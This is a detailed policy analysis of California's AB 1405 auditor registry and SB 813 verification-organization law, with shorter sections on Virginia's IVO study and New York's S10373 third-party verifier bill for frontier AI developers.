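California's AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, regulates AI auditors and lets the state remove them from a register, but it doesn't require any developer to hire one. Illinois, by contrast, requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor but sets no penalty for an auditor who does the job badly. Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 on September 9, 2026, together with SB 813, State Senator Jerry McNerney's law on independent verification organizations. StateScoop reports that Newsom mentioned "concerns raised in recent incidents" in his statement and called for national rules.

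The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to open an AI Auditor Registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct" a covered AI audit without registering. The Illinois Act's requirement that developers hire auditors takes effect a year earlier.

### A year on the suspense file

The Assembly passed an earlier, weaker version of the bill by 62 votes to 4 in June 2025, and two Senate committees approved the bill in July. On August 18 the Senate Appropriations Committee put it on the suspense file, which holds expensive bills until the committee decides on them together. On August 29 the committee declined to release it.

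The Government Operations Agency estimated that the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The money would pay for a public website, staff and complaint handling. In April, the Assembly's appropriations committee had given the same range as the initial cost only, and thought fees might cover later costs. Legislators repeated the yearly figure in August 2026, although by then they had given the agency power to investigate auditors, which it did not have under the 2025 bill.

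AB 1405 caps the annual registration fee at the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If fifty firms registered and their fees covered even the lower cost estimate, each would owe $100,000 a year, a large sum for an evaluation group with twenty staff. The agency may charge less, but the state would then have to cover the difference from its general budget.

The committee released the bill on August 13, 2026, by 5 votes to 2. The Senate replaced most of the text on August 25 and passed the new version on August 30 by 29 to 10. The Assembly agreed the same day by 60 to 6.

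### Which audits need a registered auditor

The August 2025 stall gave Bauer-Kahan time to fix a basic flaw in the bill. The July 2025 draft, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), covered only audits that a state statute required an independent third party to carry out. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) pointed out that no such requirement existed. The state would have spent millions of dollars on a register that applied to no audits until the legislature passed another law.

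A covered AI audit is now one that assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company has set up for an AI system or model and that are "necessary for compliance with state law". The audit can be voluntary. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow its own framework but does not require an audit of whether it does. If a developer in San Francisco pays a firm for one anyway, that firm will need to register from 2029, as will a law firm or consultancy that sells a trial audit of the same controls.

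The definition also extends well beyond frontier models. It would cover an audit of a hiring tool's controls if the employer needs those controls to comply with state discrimination law. On September 10, a day after signing AB 1405, Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companies that offer companion chatbots to children. The definition of such an audit in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) closely follows the wording of AB 1405. These child safety audits will therefore probably be the first compulsory audits to need a registered auditor.

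An evaluator who only tests what a model can do doesn't need to register, because those tests don't examine the company's controls. Tests of safeguards are harder to classify. If a developer promises in its framework to use a filter that blocks questions about weapons, it needs that filter to comply with SB 53, and an outside test of the filter could count as a covered audit. The law doesn't define "audit", so an assessor who wants to avoid the fee and paperwork has a reason to call such work an evaluation.

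The new definition also has a drafting problem, because it no longer mentions independence. Read literally, it covers audits by a developer's own compliance team, which would then have to register. The team could not lawfully do so, because a registered auditor must be independent of the auditee. A court would probably avoid that result by relying on the definition of an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party".

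### Does an Illinois audit of a California developer count?

In a California statute, "state law" normally means California law, and AB 1405 calls for auditors to list the California laws under which they work. An audit of compliance with the Illinois Act alone would therefore fall outside the definition. But a developer will probably write one framework for both states, and SB 53 requires the developer to follow that framework. The controls that ensure the developer runs a promised test for biological weapons risk are then necessary for compliance with California law, and an Illinois auditor has to assess them. The definition depends on which controls the auditor examines, not on which law prompted the audit.

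On that reading, most of an Illinois audit of a San Francisco developer is a covered AI audit. The auditor could argue that an audit "conducted to assess" compliance in Illinois has a different purpose. An auditor who worked entirely from Chicago could also argue that California has no authority to regulate work done elsewhere. Neither argument would help much if the auditor read the files at the developer's San Francisco offices, which Illinois allows the developer to require.

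The auditor's best defence is a clause near the end of AB 1405 that prevents the law from impeding or affecting any audit required by another statute that becomes operative before "the effective dates of this chapter". Most California laws take effect on January 1 of the following year, which here is 2027, but the registration duty starts in 2029. Illinois's audit duty begins in 2028, so the audits it requires are exempt only if the clause refers to the 2029 date.

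In the 2025 draft, this clause was due to expire on the day registration began, so it seems to have been meant to keep existing audits going until auditors could register. The 2026 amendments removed the expiry date, which helps an auditor who claims the exemption. But SB 1119's main duties begin in July 2027, so if the clause referred to 2029, it would also exempt child safety audits and leave hardly any compulsory audits for the register to cover. The earlier date makes more sense, and a careful auditor will register. California could then discipline a firm for a bad Illinois audit.

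### What goes on the register

To register, an auditor gives the agency its business name and contact details, the California laws under which it conducts covered audits, any relevant certifications, and a description of itself in no more than 500 words. It must also submit a standard operating procedure that refers to the standards the auditor applies, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and describes the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. The auditor may redact trade secrets. The agency publishes all of this with a registration number, which the auditor must show in its advertising. The auditor must report any material change within 90 days.

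Unlike the final text, the 2025 draft required the procedure to be detailed enough for an outsider to judge whether the auditor met recognised standards, and to include documents supporting the auditor's claims. A firm could satisfy the final wording by listing three ISO standards and stating that its methods rest on the experience of its staff.

The agency doesn't examine applicants or test their skills, and the law doesn't expressly allow it to turn anyone away. Auditors don't have to name their owners, investors or clients, so a reader of the register couldn't tell whether a firm earns nearly all its income from one developer, or whether a venture capital fund owns shares in both the firm and the developer. The agency may adopt regulations, and it could use them to ask for this information.

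### The report and the signed statement

A registered auditor has to give the auditee a report with six elements:

1. the scope and objectives of the audit;
2. the results, with the documentation needed to show their basis;
3. measures that would reasonably fix each deficiency, where appropriate;
4. whether the auditee has set up and followed its internal safety standards, so far as they are within the scope;
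5. the audit's limitations, including matters within the scope that the auditor did not assess and material gaps in evidence or access;
6. a signed and dated statement that the audit met the requirements of the law.

The fifth element is the most useful for judging how much the auditor did. An Illinois report describes what the auditor reviewed and leaves the reader to notice what is missing, whereas California auditors have to state what they did not review. An auditor who never opened the log of safety tests would have to say so, provided that the log was within the scope agreed by the developer and the auditor.

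The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years. Illinois has no such rule, and its developers may stop auditors from taking notes. If one audit falls under both laws, a no-notes condition would prevent the auditor from meeting California's requirement, so the auditor has a good reason to refuse the condition.

However, only the auditee has a right to the report. The developer doesn't have to publish it or send it to the state, and AB 1405 doesn't require the auditor to do so either. A developer that receives a damaging voluntary audit can therefore withhold it.

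The signed statement describes how the auditor worked but doesn't certify the findings. The 2025 draft required "each auditor" to sign and certify only that the audit was complete. The final version also covers the auditor's independence and competence, but a firm can probably sign in its own name, in which case no individual takes responsibility. SB 1119 is stricter, requiring the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury.

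### Independence, in the draft and in the law

The central rule bars an audit if the auditor has any financial, business, employment or other tie that "would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence or objectivity". Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such a tie.

Illinois bans financial interests between auditor and developer. California's rule is broader in some ways and more lenient in others. It covers a venture capital fund that owns shares in both companies, which the Illinois ban does not. It probably also covers a bonus for a clean report, though the text doesn't mention contingent fees. But it permits a shareholding too small to influence anyone, while the 2025 draft banned every financial interest apart from the fee. An evaluation group that gets most of its income from one developer can also defend all of that income as reasonable pay for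 audits.

Registered auditors also may not evaluate their own work, so a firm that materially designed a developer's safety tests cannot later audit those tests. Illinois did not settle whether auditors may do this.

| Subject | July 2025 draft | Enacted law | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of registration | 2027 | 2029 | Later |
| Audits covered | Those a state statute requires | Any audit of controls needed to comply with state law | Wider |
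| Reviewing one's own work | No rule | Banned | Tighter |
| Skills of the audit team | No rule | The team must have the skills the audit needs | Tighter |
| Job with the auditee afterwards | Barred for 12 months | Barred only during the audit | Looser |
| Job with the auditee beforehand | Any in the past 12 months rules out the audit | Only a job with material responsibility for the matter under audit | Looser |
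| False statements | No knowing material misrepresentation | No separate ban | Mixed |
| Auditee's secrets | Disclosure only in listed cases | No rule | Looser |
| Power to investigate and remove auditors | None | Given to the agency | Tighter |

The change to the employment rules is the biggest concession. The Senate Judiciary Committee had explained the two 12-month bars in the earlier draft as a way to prevent collusion. The final text says only that individuals may not "seek, solicit, negotiate for, or accept employment with the auditee" while they take part in the audit. A lead auditor can therefore approach the developer about a job as soon as the audit ends. If she hopes for one, she has the same reason to be lenient as before, and she no longer has to wait a year to take it. The record of the bill doesn't explain the change. California is unusually hostile to limits on where people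 may work, and the earlier draft had to override the state's ban on non-compete agreements to impose the waiting period.

The old wording, however, applied to the "auditor", which could be a corporation, so it was unclear whether it bound a firm's individual employees, whereas the new rules refer explicitly to individuals. The agency may also adopt further professional standards on independence and conduct, which is probably its best way to restore a waiting period.

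### No state of mind and no fine

The 2025 draft provided that an auditor "shall not knowingly make a material misrepresentation". The final law drops that sentence and doesn't use "knowingly", "reckless" or "negligent". It makes any violation by a registered auditor a ground for removal, so the agency has to prove that the auditor broke a rule but not what the auditor knew.

All three auditors who did not open the test log are therefore at risk, including the one who trusted a manager. She reported that the developer had run every promised test, but a manager's assurance is poor documentation for that result. She also failed to list the log among the matters she had not assessed. The auditor who heard the engineer's warning and the one who read the email committed the same breaches, and they would also struggle to show that they used impartial judgment in reporting their findings.

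AB 1405 sets no fine, so none of the three would pay anything. It also doesn't scale its sanctions to the severity of the misconduct, as the law on auditors of company accounts does. The agency can only remove an auditor from the register or leave it there, so it may hesitate to end a firm's California business over one careless audit.

A complaint about the unopened log would go through these steps:

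1. **Report.** A person uses the agency's website to report the auditor. Anyone may do so, including an engineer at the developer or an employee of a rival auditor.
2. **Record.** The agency keeps the complaint for as long as the auditor stays registered, plus ten years, and shares it with other state agencies where enforcement requires.
3. **Investigation.** The agency "may investigate" and obtain the information it reasonably needs, such as the auditor's working papers.
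4. **Finding.** If the auditor has broken the law, the agency has grounds to remove it and to refer the case to the Attorney General or another authority.
5. **Notice.** Before removal, the agency must explain its reasons in writing and give the auditor a reasonable opportunity "to cure or contest the removal".
6. **Removal.** The auditor may no longer offer, sell or conduct covered audits.

The agency can investigate only when someone complains, and it has no inspection programme like the PCAOB's. It can ignore a complaint, and no step has a deadline. Outsiders can rarely complain because they don't see the reports. People who work for the developer or the auditor are the most likely to know about the log.

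It is also unclear how an auditor cures a false report. Reviewing the log a year late and issuing a correction might be enough, in which case a firm that skipped the log could face no consequence beyond having to complete the audit once someone noticed. The law also sets no minimum period of exclusion, so the partners of a removed firm could register a new one the following week unless the agency writes a rule against it.

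The Attorney General would need another law to punish the auditor, most likely California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by a business that acts unlawfully. That law matters even more for people who never register. AB 1405 forbids them to audit, but its only penalty is removal from the register, which can't be applied to someone who isn't on it.

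### The accountants' route

Licensed accountants must also register, but they can mostly follow their own profession's rules. The law treats them as meeting its independence and competence rules if they comply with the California Accountancy Act and with the conduct code and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Their reports also qualify if they address the required subject matter.

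The AICPA's code has its own rules on independence and self-review, so the difference between the rules for accountants and those for other auditors may be small at first. It would grow if the agency added standards, because accountants would not have to follow them. For example, if the agency required auditors to wait before joining a developer, the rule would apply to a twenty-person evaluation group but not to a large accounting firm.

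Complaints against accountants are also handled differently. If the agency determines that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the accountant and the California Board of Accountancy. The board must then investigate under its existing powers and report the outcome to the agency. This is firmer than the ordinary process, in which the agency can decline to investigate, and the board can discipline the accountant's licence. But the wording is unclear, because it seems to remove accountants from the agency's power to investigate, yet the board's duty arises only after the agency "determines" that a violation took place. It is also uncertain whether the agency itself can remove an accountant from the register, though the removal clause does not exempt accountants.

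The board opposed the bill in 2025 and predicted inconsistencies in who could perform audits and how, as well as overlapping supervision of the same people. The 2026 amendments reduce the overlap by leaving supervision of accountants largely to the board, but they make the inconsistency worse because two firms auditing the same developer may now follow different rules and answer to different regulators.

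### Employees who report their own firm

A registered auditor may not use an employment contract or any other means to stop its employees from reporting it to the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the agency's website, and may not retaliate against those who do. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the firm is breaking AB 1405. A junior auditor who saw her firm sign off without opening the log would meet that standard even if the log later turned out to be complete, because her complaint is about the audit.

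The protection covers only reports of misconduct by the auditor, so it doesn't protect a junior auditor who reports that the developer's model is dangerous. It doesn't mention contractors, on whom small audit firms may rely for technical work. It also restrains only the audit firm, so an engineer at the developer who reports the auditor would need other laws to protect her from her own employer.

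TechNet and other industry groups called these provisions unnecessary because section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code already protects employees who report illegal conduct. They were largely right about reports to state agencies. AB 1405 does add a place to send complaints, and a firm that retaliates can also lose its registration, but the law doesn't give the employee compensation.

### Registration before standards

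Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) made the main objection at a Senate hearing on July 8, 2025. She called the bill premature and warned that a register without clear standards would encourage audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025). In a letter on AB 1018, a related bill that would have required audits of automated decisions, a coalition led by CalChamber (2025) had complained that auditors would see sensitive company information with "no standards of care or liability".

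The Business Software Alliance (2025) agreed that the field was immature but argued that states should not write AI standards at all, because international bodies already do. It noted that one ISO committee had published more than 20. The alliance preferred impact assessments, in which companies study the risks of their own products. Together, the two objections would leave California waiting for others to write the standards. That may be reasonable for software in general, but the alliance did not cite an international standard for auditing a frontier developer's safety framework.

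The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) defended the bill by noting that AI auditing firms such as Holistic AI and Babl already existed, largely because New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools. It suggested that auditors could borrow methods from other safety-critical fields until they had their own, and argued that developers' tests of their own products are just as unregulated. It also cited a survey in which 91 percent of business leaders favoured regular audits, but the survey came from KPMG, which sells audits.

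The hiring example shows that a legal duty can create a market. It is less reassuring about frontier models, because checking whether a hiring tool rejects too many women requires different skills from judging a test for biological weapons risk. The Transparency Coalition told the July hearing that business could not function without audited accounts, and called the bill "a good first step".

In 2026, Bauer-Kahan and McNerney linked their bills, AB 1405 and SB 813. According to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, a new state commission would write voluntary safety standards under SB 813, auditors registered under AB 1405 would check whether AI systems met them, and neither bill would take effect without the other. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic group, supported the two bills as complementary. But the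 version of SB 813 that Newsom signed sets up a voluntary framework under the Government Operations Agency, and the enacted text of AB 1405 doesn't refer to SB 813 or require auditors to apply any standards developed under it.

Support for AB 1405 had widened by the time Newsom signed it. Anthropic called it a "simple but important step". OpenAI endorsed it on the day of the signing, though the Business Software Alliance had opposed the bill in 2025 while listing OpenAI as a member. Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said that the company had not backed some of the bills it was now endorsing, and had reconsidered after a recent jump in AI capabilities. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step, and that audits work best when there is a defined set of expectations to audit against.

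The final text accommodates much of the Chamber's point. Auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards", but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Few or none may be available for a frontier developer's framework in 2029 unless the agency or a professional body has written some. Until they exist, the agency will find it hard to discipline an auditor for poor judgment.

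It is harder to predict whether the register will create distrust, as the Chamber feared, or too much trust. The agency must state prominently on its website that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors must show their registration number in advertisements but don't have to include the disclaimer.

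## California's SB 813: state-designated verification organizations

SB 813 lets the Government Operations Agency designate an AI auditor as an independent verification organization (IVO) if the auditor has "demonstrated expertise" in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing methods for doing so. This status is more selective than listing on the register that AB 1405 creates, which will be open to any AI auditor that files the paperwork. SB 813 does not require auditors to become IVOs or developers to hire them. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026.

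An IVO's work is meant to be closer to evaluation than to auditing. Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that auditors check the controls a company needs to comply with state law, while IVOs can test models directly and judge whether they could cause a catastrophe. But the statute defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who audits compliance controls. A later clause says that an IVO need not audit compliance with state law "in order to register with the agency". Legislators presumably added this clause so that groups that only test models could qualify. Read strictly, the definition still excludes them, and the agency will have to decide which reading to follow.

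### What the agency must do by 2028

By January 1, 2028, the agency must develop application requirements, criteria for designation, and procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. Applicants must submit their qualifications, the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and documents the agency can use to check their claims. Before setting the criteria, the agency must look at existing standards from governments, standards bodies, auditors and AI companies. It must then consider at least whether an applicant can assess the risks of a system in operation, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses.

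The agency must also convene working groups to advise it on the criteria and on "the identification of standards". The groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts, and the agency must report their findings to the legislature. The 2028 deadline doesn't apply to the groups or to that report.

The statute does not require the agency to designate any IVOs. The 2025 versions required the Attorney General to designate at least one, and critics objected that this would apply even if no applicant was good enough. The final text avoids that problem, but the agency could publish its criteria on time and then leave the list of IVOs empty for years. Designations also have no expiry date, whereas the earlier versions limited them to three years.

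### Conflicts of interest and the yearly report

An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but may not accept terms that make the payment or its size depend on the results. It should have no "operational or management dependence" on that company or its affiliates, and the company should have no control over the IVO's conclusions.

The draft of August 24, 2026 was stricter, excluding any organization with "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the party it assessed. An evaluation group that earned four-fifths of its income from one developer would have had trouble qualifying to assess that developer. Two days later, legislators removed financial dependence from the test. Under the replacement, IVOs are to ensure that financial relationships don't affect their judgment, which is hard for an outsider to verify. The final text doesn't expressly ban shareholdings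 either, though the agency could ban them in its criteria. AB 1405's independence rules will also bind an IVO when it audits compliance controls, but not when it only tests a model.

Each IVO must report once a year to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report must contain:

- summaries of the IVO's standards and methods;
- any changes to its governance policies or sources of funding that bear on its independence;
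- any changes to the information in its application.

The IVO may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full information for five years. The state will learn more about an auditor's funding from these reports than from the register, but nothing about what the IVO found. Earlier versions of the bill required verifiers to report the combined results of their assessments, the fixes they had ordered and whether companies had made them. Officials could have used those figures to spot a verifier that passed every client.

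### From a legal shield to a list of criteria

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. In March, Senator McNerney replaced the text with a scheme sponsored by Fathom, an AI policy organization. A company could volunteer for certification by an independent body in an area such as children's safety, meet a higher standard of care than the law requires, and receive some protection from lawsuits in return. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who is now a policy fellow at Fathom, helped devise the idea, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). The Dispatch described SB 813 as the first bill to put "private AI governance" into policy.

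The March version called these bodies "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs). An applicant would have sent the Attorney General a plan for auditing AI systems and reducing specific dangers, including biological weapons and models that escape control. The Attorney General could have accepted or rejected the plan but not changed it. A designated MRO would then have certified models and applications and revoked certification from those that stopped meeting its requirements.

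| Version | Who would designate the verifiers | Effect of a certificate or audit in an injury lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | A defense against every claim except intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | A presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which contrary evidence could overcome |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | None specified |
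| July 2026 | Business and Consumer Services Agency, using the commission's criteria | Relevant but not conclusive |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Relevant but not conclusive |

The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill in May 2025. When McNerney revived it in January 2026, he dropped the presumption, renamed the verifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs) and put a California AI Standards and Safety Commission in charge of designating them.

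A June rewrite of the bill gave a seven-member commission the larger task of writing standards. Minimum standards would have covered compliance with state law, and "advanced safety standards" would have applied to systems that went well beyond it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes IVOs under this plan as "super-auditors" who would apply the advanced tier. The Alliance for Secure AI, a supporter, thought the tier would let developers credibly show they had exceeded the minimum. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for fields as different as healthcare and cybersecurity. TechNet warned of conflicting state rules, citing an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut.

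The Assembly Appropriations Committee expected the commission version to have ongoing costs of tens of millions of dollars. This is likely one reason the commission and both tiers of standards were removed from the bill on August 24. The shorter bill passed the Assembly 67 to 6 and the Senate 37 to 0.

### Would private verifiers compete to be lenient?

The most heated argument was over the legal reward in the 2025 versions. In an open letter published by Fathom (2025) that April, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Lawrence Lessig and other academics and policy experts argued that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies to regulate. They said independent experts could keep standards up to date, and "certain legal protections" would give developers a reason to opt in. The bill promised a "race to the top", and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney said it would give developers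 "a strong competitive advantage". Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the prospect of predictable rules without heavy-handed regulation, but urged caution over who would certify that companies were making a genuine effort.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis of the March version, predicted the opposite, a "race to the bottom". MROs would have an incentive to lower their standards because they would compete for business from the companies they certified. The analysis also described the certificate as near-total immunity. In its example, a company buys a certified system for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could not sue the company or the developer unless the misconduct was intentional,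 and the MRO's only penalty would be losing its designation.

Other opponents focused on the bill's effect on victims. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, said that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards, and that injured people should not lose their rights because an MRO had set bad ones. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity gave the example of a certified armed drone that shoots down an airliner by accident. They argued that a developer shielded from liability could recklessly cut corners, and that the bill gave private bodies public authority with too little direction.

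The committee had the better argument about the March version. A certificate from the most lenient MRO would have protected a developer as well as one from the strictest, so the legal protection gave developers no reason to choose a strict MRO. The main safeguard was that the Attorney General could revoke an MRO's designation if a model it had certified caused significant harm. But revocation was optional, and an MRO might collect fees for years before any such harm occurred. It is less clear how much MROs would have competed with each other. Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organizations, including itself, were likely to qualify. Even then, a developer refused by one MRO would have needed only one other MRO that was more lenient.

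McNerney addressed much of this criticism by changing the defense to a rebuttable presumption. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the May version presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but "admissible evidence" to the contrary could overcome the presumption. The presumption protected only developers, so the company with the self-driving cars would no longer have been protected. The Attorney General would also have had to write conflict-of-interest rules, including a requirement to disclose an MRO's donors and its income from certification.

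The change probably also removed most of the reward for certification. People who sue for negligence already have to prove that the defendant was careless, so a rebuttable presumption would have added little to their burden. Suppose an MRO certified a model without noticing that the developer had skipped its promised test for biological weapons risk, and the model then helped someone hurt people. Under the March version, the victims would have lost unless the developer's misconduct was intentional. Under the May version, they could have rebutted the presumption by showing the court that the test was missing from the log. A lenient certificate would therefore have protected developers much less than before, and a strict one would have protected them little more than a lenient one, so they would have had little legal reason to pay for either.

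Industry groups didn't welcome the protection even in its stronger form. The Chamber of Commerce complained about undefined terms such as "heightened care" and doubted that the Attorney General's office had the technical expertise to choose MROs. TechNet wanted California to build on established standards bodies instead.

The enacted law is close to the Consumer Attorneys' position. If a developer is sued over harm from its AI system, an audit that followed "a standard identified under this chapter" is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. The Business Software Alliance objected in August 2026 that the bill doesn't specify who identifies a standard, or how. It also feared that companies would buy audits defensively, and asked for a clause stating that the lack of an audit could not establish negligence. Legislators didn't add one, though under the law failure to comply with a standard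 doesn't create liability by itself. The alliance is right about the gap, since the working groups will advise on identifying standards but no provision specifies when a standard counts as identified. This may not matter much in practice, because a court could usually consider a competent safety audit even without the law's provision on audit evidence.

### What designation adds, and what an IVO can lose

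Unlike registration, designation lets the agency judge an auditor's competence before the work starts. It could also include evaluators who only test models, if the agency reads the definition broadly.

The quality of this check depends almost entirely on criteria that the agency has yet to write. The Business Software Alliance points out that the statute requires no minimum experience, no record of similar work, no recognized accreditation and no independent validation of an applicant's methods. It warns that a weak organization could gain credibility with customers, courts and the public simply because the state had designated it. The agency must state on its website that publishing its criteria isn't an endorsement of any AI system, but the disclaimer doesn't mention the IVOs, which designation is meant to vouch for.

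When the agency writes its procedures for suspension and termination, it must provide for considering:

1. failures to follow appropriate standards;
2. material misrepresentations in the IVO's application, audit reports or required disclosures;
3. conflicts of interest that impair its independence;
4. inadequate documentation;
5. conduct that reasonably calls its integrity, objectivity or competence into question;
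6. lapses in cybersecurity.

None of these grounds depends on what the IVO knew. If the three auditors who never opened the test log were IVOs, all three could lose their designation. That includes the one who trusted a manager, because her report was wrong about something important and her competence is in doubt. The agency could suspend her designation and terminate the other two. AB 1405 doesn't let the agency match the sanction to the misconduct like this.

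An IVO that lost its designation would lose only the state's mark of approval. SB 813 sets no fine, and the organization could go on testing models for any developer willing to hire it. It could also continue to audit compliance unless the agency separately removed it from the register. Clients who wanted a credible verifier would probably leave, but a developer that had chosen the IVO for its leniency might stay. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other industry groups asked for a system in which auditors face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence, but SB 813 provides only the reputational ones.

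The agency may also struggle to discover poor work. SB 813 creates no complaints system or inspections, and it doesn't give the agency an express right to see an IVO's working papers. The 2025 versions would have made verifiers keep their documents for ten years. AB 1405's rules partly fill these gaps when an IVO carries out a covered audit, but not when it only evaluates a model. If an IVO reported a test result it never obtained, the agency would probably find out only from an employee or the developer, and SB 813 contains no whistleblower protection for either.

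For about a year, designation could be California's only control of this kind. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, says SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027. The agency's criteria are due a year later, and AB 1405's register opens in 2029. An IVO designated early in 2028 could therefore audit a developer under the Illinois Act before AB 1405's rules applied to it.

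### Virginia's study

Virginia has so far ordered only a study, through HB 797 and SB 384 in 2026. HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend legislation, according to the Transparency Coalition. The licensing authority could be an existing state agency or a new one. The coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027, so the commission would need to finish its recommendations by around the end of 2026.

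The commission's most important decision will be whether an organization needs the licence to operate. If it does, losing the licence would be a much heavier penalty than losing a Californian designation, and Virginia would need fair procedures for revoking it. An optional licence would work much like designation under SB 813. Either way, Virginia will have to decide whether developers get anything for using a licensed IVO. If the state offers them protection from lawsuits, as Fathom first proposed in California, Virginia's legislators will face the same argument about lenient verifiers. A federal draft bill also proposes to license IVOs and could supersede Virginia's decisions.

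## New York's S10373: rules for third-party verifiers

New York's legislators dropped compulsory audits from the RAISE Act before passing it in 2025. In May 2026 State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the act's sponsor in the Senate, introduced a bill to restore them. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would require every large frontier developer to hire a "third party verifier" once a year, and a state office would eventually decide who qualifies as one.

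The bill went to the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee on May 15, and FastDemocracy's *S 10373* records no vote. It was still in committee in mid-November, without a co-sponsor, according to *Require Outside AI Audits*, a bill-tracking page. The Assembly introduced a companion bill with the same text, the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), on July 29 at the request of Assemblymember Jordan Wright and sent it to the Science and Technology Committee. Unpassed bills lapse when New York's two-year session ends on December 31, so supporters will almost certainly have to start again in 2027.

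### What the verifier would check

The verifier's report would have to assess four things:

1. whether the developer complied with its frontier AI framework, with "any instances of noncompliance";
2. where the framework needs more clarity or detail so that someone can judge compliance;
3. whether the developer's redactions in its published documents were lawful;
4. whether anything the developer told the public or the government about catastrophic risk, or about its compliance, is inconsistent with the verifier's findings.

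Illinois auditors need to report only material deviations. A New York verifier would also have to report a test that ran two weeks late.

The fourth item would require the verifier to report an inconsistency, but not to decide whether the developer lied. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which gave the RAISE Act its final form, has the same good-faith excuse as California's law, but a verifier would have to report the inconsistency even when that excuse applied. If the developer had announced that it tested its latest model for biological weapons risk and the log showed no such test, the verifier would report both the missing test and the untrue announcement. The Attorney General and the courts would decide whether the developer had an excuse.

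The developer would have to give the verifier everything it had submitted to the state, unredacted versions of what it had published, and any other material "reasonably necessary" for the work. These materials would include safety incident reports, but the verifier would have no explicit duty to check whether the developer had reported every incident.

S10373 would let the office or the Attorney General inspect the unredacted report on request, whereas in Illinois the Agency and the Attorney General can ask only for a redacted one. The developer would have to keep the report for at least five years, and the public could not obtain it through a freedom of information request. The verifier would publish a summary within 60 days of finishing, and the developer would then have 15 days to link to it. Illinois lets the developer post the summary, which gives the developer more control over how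 unfavorable findings are presented.

Unlike the Illinois Act, the bill doesn't itself require the verifier to sign the report or describe its methods there. It leaves the report's minimum contents to later regulations. Until those regulations existed, a verifier who never opened the test log could omit that fact from the report without breaking any specific rule.

### Who could be a verifier

A verifier is any "person", other than an affiliate of a large frontier developer, whom a large frontier developer engages to check compliance with its framework. The RAISE Act defines a person to include individuals as well as firms and nonprofits. At first the bill would require no expertise, and before 2029 a developer could use a verifier "of their choosing". During this period, New York would allow John Curran's neighbour, whom the Illinois amendments ruled out, and the developer's former head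 of safety, if she had sold her shares.

Starting January 1, 2029, S10373 would allow developers to use only verifiers accredited by the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which administers the RAISE Act.

| | Before 2029 | From 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may verify | Anyone except an affiliate of a large frontier developer | Only verifiers with DIGIT's accreditation |
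| Expertise | No rule | Corporate compliance and frontier model safety |
| Pay that depends on the results | Banned | Banned |
| A financial stake in the other party | Banned in both directions | No ban in the bill; DIGIT could impose one |
| Taking a job with a developer afterwards | No rule | DIGIT could forbid it for a period |
| Sanction for a bad verification | None | Loss of accreditation, on grounds that DIGIT would set |

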